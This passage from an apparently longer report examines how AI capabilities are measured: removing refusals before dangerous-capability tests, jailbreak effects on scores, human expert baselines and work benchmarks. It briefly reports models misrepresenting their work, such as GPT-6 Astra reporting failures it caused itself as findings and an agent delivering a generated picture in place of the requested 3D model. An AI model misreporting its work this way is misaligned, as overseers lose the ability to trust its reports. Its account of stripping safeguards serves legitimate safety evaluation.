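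Removing refusals barely changed accuracy, which ranged from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. But it raised compliance from under 5% for most of the original models to as much as 95%. For a model with 85% accuracy, an increase in compliance from 5% to 95% would raise the product of accuracy and compliance from 0.04 to 0.81. Among the original models, this product stayed roughly constant as size increased, because larger models were more accurate but also refused more. Someone who tested only the original models could have concluded that the danger was not growing.

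The product is a crude measure. It combines accuracy on one set of questions with compliance on another, so it will be too high if models are worse at dangerous tasks than at the harmless ones, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. Guessing also inflates it, since a model that knew no biology would get about 25% of four-option questions right. With 95% compliance, that model's "capability" would be 0.24, several times the figure for most of the original models.

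Fine-tuning could also damage the models in ways that multiple-choice questions did not reveal. When the researchers asked harmless trivia questions and graded the written answers, some fine-tuned models did 10 to 30 points worse than the originals, though the damage was smaller in larger models. Another method of removing refusals left answer quality about the same. A model that no longer refuses may therefore perform below its best, so an evaluator should check it on ordinary questions before trusting its scores on dangerous ones.

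In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, Wallace and colleagues first rewarded the model for complying with requests it would normally refuse. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model's scores on general science questions stayed about the same. They then trained another version on biology and on using a web browser, to approximate what a well-funded group could do with the weights. That version did better than the experts on the long-answer test, on which the released model had scored zero.

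Not all of this improvement came from ability the model already had. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gains in biology to the browser and to the model no longer refusing, and some to greater skill. The result shows that someone could build an expert-level system for this test from the model, which is what a risk assessor needs to know. The version trained only to stop refusing, preferably tested without the browser, would better show how much the original model already knew. Even the fully trained version, which matched experts on this test, fell short of them at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

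The original model never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and training it on hacking problems hardly raised its scores. In simulated attacks on computer networks, every version scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. Unlike the zero in biology, this one gave the researchers good reason to think the model lacked the ability at that time. The model tried, several methods of improving it failed, and most of its mistakes were general ones, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon. The researchers could not rule out that a better harness or better training data would have helped.

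The two zeros would look the same in a table of default scores. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that even after this training the model did not reach the company's "High" level of capability in biology or hacking. The evidence for that conclusion would have been much weaker if OpenAI had based it on the version that refused.

Wallace and colleagues also used a helpful-only version of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, as a proxy for the most an attacker could get from o3 with a jailbreak. This is reasonable if jailbreaks can only remove refusals or make the model perform worse, and the small losses in Zhu's study suggest that the best jailbreaks come close to that limit. But a better prompt or harness might still raise the helpful-only score, so it is not a strict maximum.

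Comparisons between models are harder, because nobody has the same access to all of them. Some of the rival models also refused the long-answer test, and OpenAI used jailbreaks to get answers from them, while it had fine-tuned its own model. The jailbreak tax may therefore have lowered the rivals' scores but not gpt-oss's. Wallace and colleagues accept that they probably underestimated the rivals' worst-case abilities. They wanted to know whether gpt-oss would add much to what other open models could already do, so this error was on the safe side. The same error would bias a ranking of which model reasons best about biology.

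Independent researchers usually have the least access. They can jailbreak a commercial model but cannot test the helpful-only version, so on questions the model refuses, they have no normal accuracy to compare the jailbroken score with. For this reason, Nikolić and colleagues ask developers to give researchers access to versions without safeguards.

### Why success counts for more than failure

A jailbreak can get a model to answer a difficult virology problem that it would normally refuse, but it doesn't teach the model virology. Unless the jailbreak contained the solution, a correct answer must have come from the model. Correct answers to enough such problems are therefore good evidence of ability, provided that researchers check for lucky guesses and for answers the model had seen before.

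A jailbroken model may get a problem wrong because it doesn't know the answer, or because the jailbreak garbled the question, distracted the model or made it lose track of its reasoning. The score alone can't separate these explanations. So a jailbroken model that beats the experts on a test has at least expert-level ability on those questions, but if it scores below them, its normal ability might still be higher than theirs.

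One might try to correct a low score by adding the tax back. If a jailbreak costs a share *t* of accuracy, then

*A*₀ = *A*_J / (1 − *t*)

For the model that scored 69% under a jailbreak with a tax of 8%, this gives 0.69/0.92, or the original 75%. But the correction is accurate only if the estimate of *t* is. A jailbroken score of 30% would imply a normal accuracy of about 32% if the tax were 5%, and 75% if it were 60%. Both taxes are well within the range researchers have found, so an average from another model or another kind of test is no use here.

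Evaluators can measure how much a particular jailbreak lowers a model's performance by applying it to harmless questions of similar difficulty, which the model would answer anyway. If the model does about as well as usual on those, its failures on the dangerous questions are more likely to reflect gaps in its knowledge. This inference assumes that the jailbreak affects both sets of questions equally. It also requires separating wrong answers from refusals, since a jailbreak may stop the model from refusing questions on one subject but not another.

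Evaluators can also try more than one jailbreak. In Souly and colleagues' tests, most of the 37 jailbreaks produced poor answers from GPT-4o and two other models. But when the researchers took the best answer to each question across all the jailbreaks, every model's average score was at least 0.95 out of 1. An evaluator who had tried only one typical jailbreak would have badly underestimated what the models could be made to say. But as with repeated tries at a mathematics problem, part of that high score is due to whoever picks out the best answer.

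## Which humans the model is compared with, and how

A model that outscores experts on a test has shown expert-level ability on it only if the experts' score is sound. That score depends on who took the test, how long they had, what they could look up and how hard they tried, much as a model's score depends on its prompt and harness. Researchers often report much less detail about the human test-takers and their conditions than about the model's setup.

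In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the papers behind 101 benchmarks that test models on questions about pictures. Fifty-two of the papers reported no human score, and another 28 reported one without giving the number of people tested. Only one paper stated a time limit, and only one stated the screen resolution. The original researchers may have tested people carefully, as Kang and colleagues point out, but nobody can now check or repeat what they did.

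Kang and colleagues tested how much such details matter by giving people 960 questions from ten of these benchmarks. Participants saw each picture either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and read the question either before or after the picture. With two options per question, people who saw the picture briefly before reading the question got 66.9% right, while those who read the question first and could look as long as they liked got 81.0%. Of 20 models that answered the same questions, 13 beat the first group but only 6 beat the second.

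Ordinary differences in procedure can affect human scores too, not just extreme conditions like an 80-millisecond glimpse. On V\*, a test of finding small details in large pictures, the published human score is 98.95%. Kang and colleagues' participants reached 60.6% at best on a sample of its questions, perhaps because they could not zoom in and some details were too small to make out. A model that scored 80% would be far below the published human score but far above the new one.

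### What a fair comparison requires

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, consulted 23 experts and drew up a checklist for companies that report chemical and biological tests of their models. Under the checklist, a report that compares the model with people should say who they were, how the testers recruited them and got them to perform well, what they scored, and how their test differed from the model's. If it makes no such comparison, it should explain why and offer another standard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from that spring against the checklist. The developers gave many of the details inconsistently and left out a few.

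The checklist covers only reporting, so a company could describe a very poor comparison in full and still satisfy it. To make the comparison fair, researchers must first decide which people the claim is about. McCaslin and colleagues note that some reports place a model "above human average" without defining how expert those humans were. Recruitment can also distort the sample, because specialists who agree to spend hours on a test may be more junior or more confident than those who decline.

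The people compared with the model also need expertise in the subject of each question, which a job title does not guarantee. A virologist who has spent a career sequencing genomes may know little about growing viruses in cells. If researchers give every virologist the same broad test, they are partly measuring breadth of knowledge, and a language model will almost always know about more subjects than one person. Matching the questions to each person's specialty lets researchers find out whether the model is as good as the colleague a scientist would consult.

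Motivation affects the comparison because experts, unlike models, may get bored and guess. A bonus for each correct answer, like the one the ARC Prize Foundation paid for each game, gives people a reason to keep trying. Kang and colleagues also used attention checks and removed one participant for clicking through. Such exclusions raise the human score, so researchers should set the exclusion rule before they see any results. Otherwise they could remove people just for doing badly.

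Equal time is harder to define, as the olympiad results showed, and a person stopped after ten minutes may have been about to find the answer. McFadyen and colleagues' advice to publish a model's scores at several budgets would also work for people. If experts score 60% after ten minutes and 75% after an hour, a model at 70% does better than experts given ten minutes but worse than experts given an hour.

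Human participants should have tools that suit the claim being tested, as the earlier comparisons with and without tools showed, and researchers now have to record whether any participant used a chatbot. Instructions need the same care, because evaluators may try dozens of prompts on a model and include worked examples, but give people a single page of directions and no practice. The number of answer options also matters. When Kang and colleagues restored the original two to five options on a subset of their questions, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points, partly because guesses were less likely to be right.

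Finally, the same markers should grade the human and model answers without knowing which is which. First Proof Project's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) comes close to this for research mathematics. Mathematicians submitted ten problems they had solved but not published, and about 30 expert referees graded the AI systems' solutions double-blind, with separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution. To compare the systems with mathematicians, researchers could include human proofs among the solutions being graded.

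### GPQA and its experts

GPQA, published in 2023, is probably the source of the most widely quoted expert score. The full test has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, all written by specialists. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts who held or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from outside the field answered 34% correctly, although they could search the web and spent an average of more than 30 minutes per question. Random guessing would give 25%.

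The test therefore has at least two human baselines, 31 points apart. According to labindex, a website that catalogues benchmarks, the experts' score rises to 74% if one disregards clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards, which gives a third baseline. The 74% figure is a reasonable estimate of what careful experts know, but 65% is the better comparison for an ordinary model score, which also counts mistakes the model might recognise if shown the answers.

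Most developers report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. The test's creators kept a question for this subset only if both experts who checked it answered correctly and most non-experts answered wrongly. An official answer is more likely to be right if two specialists reach it independently, but selecting questions this way also raises the expert score.

Suppose that experts have a 90% chance of answering each question in one half of a test and a 40% chance in the other half, so that they average 65%. Two experts will both be right on 0.9², or 81%, of the easier questions, but on only 0.4², or 16%, of the harder ones. If the researchers keep only the questions that both got right, about 83.5% of those left are from the easier half. A new expert would then average

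0.835 × 90% + 0.165 × 40% ≈ 82%

Selecting the questions raised the expert score by 17 points without any change in what the experts know. The two experts who did the selecting would, by construction, score 100% on the remaining questions, so their answers cannot serve as a baseline. The rule about non-experts lowers their score, which makes the gap between the two groups look wider than it is.

This selection makes the expert standard harder for a model to beat, but sources differ on what the experts scored. *GPQA*, a page in the documentation of the British government's library of AI tests, gives the expert baseline as 69.7%, while labindex gives 81.3% for the Diamond subset. When the library's maintainers ran the subset in December 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71.7%, with a standard error of about 3 points, which is level with the experts by the first figure but well behind them by the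 second.

The best models are now so far ahead of humans that it hardly matters which humans they are compared with. LLM Reference's *GPQA* lists an October 2026 run by Epoch AI in which Google's Gemini 4 scored highest, with 96.4%.

| Who answered | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts with web access | All 448 | 34% |
| Experts | All 448 | 65% |
| Experts, disregarding clear mistakes | All 448 | 74% |
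| Experts | Diamond | 69.7% or 81.3% |
| Gemini 4 (October 2026) | Diamond | 96.4% |

A score of 96.4% means that Gemini missed about seven questions. Labindex cites an estimate by Epoch AI that about 8% of the Diamond questions, or roughly 16, may be invalid. If that is right, Gemini gave the official answer to several questions that have no sound answer, whether by luck, by guessing what the author had in mind, or by having seen the answers in training. The last few points on this test are therefore a poor measure of scientific reasoning. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, the company has stopped running the test on new models because scores have reached their ceiling.

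### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety took more care over expertise when they built the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. Its questions describe an experiment, often with a photograph, and ask what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, virologists averaging just under six years of research experience, some recruited at a conference, submitted more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. The team then dropped any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322.

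Each virologist in the human baseline listed their areas of expertise and received questions chosen to match. They could use the internet, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a forum post about the test. SecureBio later asked some of them whether they used language models in their work, and all said no, so chatbots probably did not help them much. The virologists averaged 22.1% on the questions matched to their expertise.

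OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. SecureBio also compared it with each virologist on the questions that virologist was given, and it beat 94% of them. This is better than comparing two averages, because the model and the virologist answer the same questions, all within the virologist's specialty. It also shows how much the virologists varied. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%, about one and a half times the average virologist's score, but a quarter of the virologists still did better.

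The experts' score of 22% measures how often they agreed with the official answers, which are the consensus of a few virologists. A participant who disagrees with the consensus is marked wrong, even if they know something the others do not. SecureBio was surprised at how seldom individuals found the consensus and how often the models did. It suggests that the models have absorbed the views of very many specialists and so benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd". It also noticed a few cases in which models consistently gave a different answer from the official one, and asked how to measure progress once experts' judgement is no longer a reliable standard.

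If SecureBio's explanation is right, a single virologist is a weak baseline. Scientists with a failed experiment usually ask several colleagues, so a panel of virologists who could confer would be a more realistic one. A panel might score far above 22% if its members make different mistakes, but barely above it if they make the same ones, and the individual scores don't show how much their mistakes overlap.

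The models have since improved a great deal. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2, 2026), OpenAI's model scored about 61% with its separate biology filters switched off, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. It did equally well on a revised version of the test that is more resistant to shortcuts. SecureBio excluded refused questions from these scores, but including them would be unlikely to close a gap of almost 40 points.

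Smaller gaps would need more careful interpretation, because the test has several versions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses only the questions without pictures, on which experts scored 21.1%, and warns that its results do not apply to the full test. Human scores on the two versions are nearly the same, but a model that reads photographs badly could do much better on the text-only version than on the full test.

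### Ten forecasters and ten bots

Both tests rely on experts to decide the right answer. Forecasting tournaments instead ask about future events and check the predictions against what happens. One typical question was how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. No model can have memorised the answers, and nobody can find them online.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, uses this method to compare AI systems with ten of its professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros. In the spring of 2026, 173 bots made predictions on 297 questions, and the Pros answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. It picked the ten best bots by their results on the questions the Pros had not answered. As with the Diamond questions, the selection method matters, because picking the bots by their results on the shared questions would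 have favoured those that had been lucky there.

Metaculus then combined each group into a team. On a yes-or-no question, for instance, the team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities. The head-to-head score compares the two teams' accuracy on each question. Zero means they did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The bots averaged −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in the spring of 2026.

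*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an even smaller gap for the summer, −0.26 points per question (*p* = 0.935). If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 93.5% of the time, so the Pros' lead is no evidence that they are better.

This result does not prove that the teams are equal, either. A gap of 0.26 with that *p*-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 6.5 points in the Pros' favour to 6 points in the bots'. That range excludes a lead close to the 20 points of 2025, but it includes a modest advantage for either side. For the spring result, Metaculus gives a narrower range, from 4.87 points in the Pros' favour to 2.37 in the bots'. The average gap was larger in the spring, but the narrower range makes that result better evidence that the two teams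 were close.

The comparison also depends on treating the forecasters as teams. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, four of the ten Pros beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. Metaculus considers the team result more rigorous because ranking more individuals makes it more likely that luck puts someone in the wrong place. But a client choosing between one forecaster and one bot might care more about the individual ranking.

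The bots are also more than bare chatbots. GreeneiBot2, the spring winner, ran several news and research services in parallel and combined repeated forecasts. Metaculus enters its own simpler bots, which give a model a news summary and a standard prompt, and only one of those reached the top 20. The tournament therefore shows that well-built forecasting systems perform close to the level of a team of professionals, but it supports only a weaker claim about the models alone.

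People also dispute similar results in forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares models with "superforecasters", people with exceptional records of prediction. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells the superforecasters' predictions, objected that it had not found language models to be their equals in its client work, though it admitted that the sample was small. It also cited the Pros' "large margin" over the bots in Metaculus's tournaments. The Pros had such a margin in both tournaments in the first half of 2025 but in neither of those in 2026.

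### How many experts are enough

Suppose a model scores 90% on a test of 198 questions, and ten experts average 70%. The experts' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, so most lie between 60% and 80%. The model's score is 20 points above the experts' average, but both figures are uncertain, because the model might have done better or worse on another 198 questions, and another ten experts would have had a different average.

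The standard error of the model's score is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 198) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 points

and that of the experts' average is

10 / √10 ≈ 3.2 points

Independent errors combine by adding their squares, so the standard error of the gap is √(2.1² + 3.2²), or about 3.8 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 7.5 points. The model's true lead over the average expert is therefore probably between 12.5 and 27.5 points. (A more exact method allows for the fact that ten people give only a rough idea of the spread, and widens the margin to about 8.)

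Most of this uncertainty comes from the experts. The table gives the margin for tests of other sizes, assuming the scores and the spread stay the same.

| Experts | Questions | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 198 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 396 | 6.9 |
| 10 | Unlimited | 6.2 |
| 20 | 198 | 6.1 |
| 40 | 198 | 5.2 |

Adding ten more experts reduces the margin more than adding unlimited questions would. Unlimited questions would give the researchers the model's exact score, but they would still be judging a whole profession by ten of its members.

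This holds only if the spread reflects real differences between the experts. When a person with a true accuracy of 70% answers 198 questions, luck moves the score by about 3 points, so a spread of 10 points is mostly real. If each expert answers only 20 questions, luck moves each score by about 10 points, and the whole spread could be noise. Giving each expert more questions would then help. Giving the model and the experts the same questions and comparing their results question by question also helps, since an unusually hard set then lowers both scores.

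The experts' average score is a poor guide to how many experts the model would beat. Even outscoring all ten experts in a sample supports only the claim that the model is better than roughly three-quarters of the profession. A model better than just 74% of the profession would still beat ten randomly chosen members about 5% of the time, because 0.74^10 is about 0.05. A model would have to beat 29 out of 29 experts to show, at the same level of confidence, that it is better than 90% of them, which is the standard for Morris and colleagues' "Expert" level. For their "Virtuoso" level, the 99th percentile, it would have to beat 299 out of 299. Few studies test nearly that many specialists, so claims about the very top of a profession usually rest on assumptions about how ability is distributed.

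The International Network recommends that human baselines be statistically robust but sets no minimum number of people. The number needed depends on the claim. Five experts may be enough to show that a model scoring 95% is better than the average of a profession whose members all score close to 50%, while hundreds may be too few to separate two scores 2 points apart.

### When "as good as an expert" is justified

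To test the claim that a chatbot is as good as a hospital pharmacist at spotting dangerous drug combinations, researchers would draw pharmacists at random from a register, pay them for accuracy, and give them their usual databases and a realistic amount of time. They would use new cases that no participant had helped to write or select. Where possible, they would determine the right answers from what happened to the patients, because a panel's opinion would favour whichever side's answers were closer to the panel's own views.

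The researchers would also have to decide beforehand how much worse the chatbot could be and still count as equally good. If they choose 5 points, the chatbot passes only if the whole range of plausible differences lies above −5, so a small study that finds "no significant difference" would not be enough. If both sides average 85% and the pharmacists' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, testing 30 pharmacists and using 300 cases gives a margin of error of about 5.4 points, which is too wide. Using 60 pharmacists and 400 cases would reduce it to about 4.3.

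Even then, equal averages could hide an important difference. A chatbot might catch rare combinations that most pharmacists miss, but overlook a common and deadly one that nearly every pharmacist would catch. Researchers can look for this by checking the chatbot's answers on the cases that almost all the pharmacists got right. Kang and colleagues made a similar check on their picture questions and found that individual models missed many questions that people could answer, but seldom the same ones. Of 518 questions that people got right when they knew what to look for, only two were missed by nine or more of the eleven strongest models. Researchers therefore have to check the particular model that a hospital means to use, since another model's good record would not show where this one fails.

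## Whether test results carry over to reliable work

The person who writes an exam question has usually defined the problem, gathered the relevant facts and decided what counts as correct. An architect's client may provide a scanned floor plan and some photographs and ask for a better bathroom, and the architect has to work out the rest. A model could beat architects on an exam and still do this badly, so researchers have begun testing models on the work itself.

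### Real freelance projects

In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues built a test from jobs that freelancers had done for pay. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the test's 240 projects come from the freelancing website Upwork and cover 23 fields, such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Together the projects were worth just over $144,000, or about $600 each.

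An agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver finished work. Human judges compare its work with the professional's, and the agent passes if a reasonable client would consider its work at least as good. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. About a year later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a pass rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

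| Agent or model | Reported | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Mid-2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mid-2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Mid-2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The mid-2026 figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Center, which developed the index with the company Scale AI, had also changed the test conditions by then. It ran each model in its developer's own programming harness, added a tool for seeing and clicking on the screen, and allowed up to 24 hours per project. A separate "critic" agent reviewed each project as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects better harnesses as well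 as better models.

Even excellent freelancers might not pass every time. If a second, equally good professional redid all 240 projects and the judges never called a tie, they would prefer the second professional's work about half the time. Ties would raise the pass rate, perhaps to nearly 100% if the judges pass anything a client would accept. Human level on this test is therefore somewhere between 50% and 100%, and 41.3% may be closer to it than it seems.

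Some failures were hard to spot. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and untextured. The Center tried replacing the human judges with an AI agent it had calibrated on older models. The agent passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human judges had passed 6.25%. To catch the fake picture, a judge had to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it, and operating such programs is among agents' weakest skills.

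A model can be useful well before it reaches human level. Suppose a company lets Fable 5.2 try each $600 project first, pays somebody to check the result, and hires a freelancer whenever the work fails. This saves money if the model and the checking together cost less than 41.3% of $600, or about $248. But the company still needs the checker and the freelancer, so the saving would not show that the model can do the job by itself.

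### Office work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) got a much more favourable result in *GDPval*, at about the time when the best freelance agent was passing 2.5% of projects. Their OpenAI test covers 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks based on their own work, and experts compared the models' work with human work without knowing which was which. The best models of 2025 were approaching the experts in quality.

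Both tests compare a model's work with a professional's, so their results probably differ mostly because the work differs. Many of the freelance projects require using graphical programs for 3D modelling, animation or sound. A result from one test is weak evidence of how well a model would do in the occupations the other covers.

Epoch AI, the research group whose benchmark comparisons appeared earlier, tried to automate some of its own work by giving six models 11 of its daily tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes.

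One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes would be hard to catch with an exam. While running an experiment on other models, it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. It analysed the data correctly but did not detect that the experiment was faulty.

A model that meets 65% of the requirements can also still be far from completing the whole task. If a task has ten requirements and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one, that chance must be about 93% for the model to meet all ten half the time. The requirements that models fail may also be the hardest. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

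In a later round, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that these newer models also fell short of the employee standard. However, Epoch had removed a basic charting task from the original test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. A test that drops tasks once models can do them will tend to show models falling short, no matter how many tasks they have taken over.

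### The time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures models by their 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model would complete half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a human expert, so it measures difficulty. Models are usually several times faster than the expert.

To find the human times, METR hires specialists with an average of about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. It averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then attempts more than a hundred tasks, six times each, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form, where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer:

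chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Setting the chance to 80% gives

80% horizon = *h* / 4^(1/*b*)

GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. If *b* were 1, its 80% horizon would be a quarter of that, or 34 minutes. If *b* were 0.5, it would be a sixteenth, or less than 9 minutes. The 80% horizon can therefore be much shorter than the 50% horizon when success falls only gradually with task length.

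Success falls gradually as tasks get longer because length is only a rough guide to difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It reaches 80% success only on much shorter tasks, few of which it always fails. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5 has an even chance on every task of that length. An employer who knew which tasks it always completes could rely on it for those.

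The best models have become hard to measure this way. METR (2026) noted in January that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Later models are probably even further beyond the test's range. The AI Security Institute's 14-hour estimate for hacking tasks, mentioned earlier, was an 80% horizon.

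Employers often need much more than 80% reliability. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because estimating one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It finds similar trends at 50% and 80% and expects the same at higher levels. If so, the length of task that a model can do almost without fail is also growing quickly, but nobody has measured that length.

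A long time horizon on METR's tasks may not carry over to a job. The tasks come with complete instructions and can be scored by a program, whereas most jobs involve other people and unwritten knowledge. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. It therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or an outside contractor. Someone who already knew the project might do the same work much faster.

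On the freelance projects, models were no less successful at work that takes people longer. They could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly, but they finished some digital art that would take a person hours. The Center for AI Safety concluded that the time horizon does not suit such varied work. Although a 16-hour horizon in software is good evidence of how well models handle software work, it is very little evidence of how well they would handle animation.

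### Getting easy questions right every time

A model that is right 97% of the time gets five questions in a row right only 86% of the time if its errors are independent, because 0.97^5 is about 0.86. Researchers write pass^*k* for the chance that all of *k* tries succeed. It falls as the number of tries rises, unlike pass@*k*, which is the chance that at least one try succeeds.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested both kinds of performance on 544 questions that people find easy. One example is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 sets of four similar versions, and 18 models answered each version six times, without tools. From these answers the researchers estimated how often a model would answer all four versions correctly on four tries each, for sixteen correct answers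 in total. The five best models averaged 85.8%.

| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
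| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |

The 85.8% almost matches the result for five independent tries only by coincidence. If each of sixteen answers independently had a 97% chance of being right, a model would get them all right only about 61% of the time. The best models did much better than that because their errors are concentrated in a few questions. GPT-6.2 Astra gets 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right every time. It almost always solves a question on every try or on none, so asking it again would seldom help.

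A model that misses one version of a question usually solves the others. When the top twelve models made mistakes on a set of versions, all the mistakes were in a single version 61% to 85% of the time. A user therefore can't assume that a model will read a picture correctly because it read a similar one correctly. A model from another company may not catch the mistake. In one set of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version but rarely failed the other three.

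Kelly and colleagues infer that leading models rarely lack the ability to solve a set of questions, because the models solved nearly every set at least once in sixteen answers. This standard is too low to support the conclusion, since a model could meet it by always solving one version and always missing the other three. GPT-6.2 Astra's few errors look more like small, stable gaps in ability than inconsistency. Inconsistency is a bigger problem for weaker models such as GPT-6 Luna, which got 85.4% of questions right at least once in four tries but only 60.9% right every time.

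An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to errors in visual perception, and a second AI judge largely agreed. The models misjudged positions and directions, or miscounted objects, especially when one partly hid another. Many answers were off by one. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 short questions that are also easy for people, likewise found consistent weaknesses in models' vision.

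More thinking did little to correct this. When the researchers raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its score for getting all sixteen answers right rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions. A model that misreads a picture can reason correctly from there and still get the wrong answer. This matters for work such as architecture, which requires reading plans as well as making calculations.

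### How reliable people are

People also miss easy questions. Four people answered one version of each question in the exam, using pen and paper but no calculator or other tools, and were right 90.8% of the time. The best models did better on a single try. However, the researchers kept only questions that at least three of the four people had solved, which raised the human score. On the larger set before this selection, people were right 80.3% of the time. The researchers also kept only questions that some model had missed, which lowered the scores of models like those they had used. Neither score is a good estimate of how often people or models make mistakes in everyday tasks.

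Nobody asked the same person for sixteen answers, so the human rate can only be estimated. If people made independent errors 9.2% of the time, they would get all sixteen right only about 21% of the time. If each person instead missed whole sets of questions and answered everything else perfectly, the figure would be about 91%. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) suggests that the true figure lies between these two. When people in that study were shown everyday reasoning questions they had already got wrong, their first and second answers were only moderately consistent. The best models' 86% may therefore be above or below human level.

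People and models also make different mistakes. Kelly and colleagues found that people did worst on mathematics and on reasoning with language, and best on vision, while the models did the reverse. When asked to list the capital letters in a sentence, three of four people left one out or added one. People are used to such slips, and employers have long used proofreading and second signatures to catch them. People would be much more surprised by a colleague who could prove theorems but repeatedly miscounted the keys on a ring, and few offices have a procedure for catching that kind of mistake.

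The other work tests provide less information about human error. METR leaves failed human attempts out of its average times, so its time horizon compares models with people who finished the task. The freelance index judges each project against one professional's work and does not show how often another professional would match it.

### Missing ability or a poor setup

One possible explanation for the gap between exams and work is that work requires abilities that exams do not test and models lack. The Center for AI Safety found that agents tended to be too optimistic about their own work and rarely looked at it critically, and Astra's faulty experiment fits this description. Mollick (2026) takes a similar view in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI because it is general and often expert but still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

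Mollick adds that the remaining gaps are no longer simple errors or hallucinations. That may be true of the writing and programming that most people use chatbots for. With pictures, though, simple errors are still common enough that Fable 5.2 got all sixteen answers right on only 62.4% of the vision sets.

The other explanation is that the work tests, like the exams before them, understate what the models can do. The Center reports that adding the critic improved the freelance results. If the critic ran on the same model as the worker, the model could recognise at least some of its faults, but the earlier harness had not made it look for them. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that models did better at office work with more reasoning effort, more background information and a better harness.

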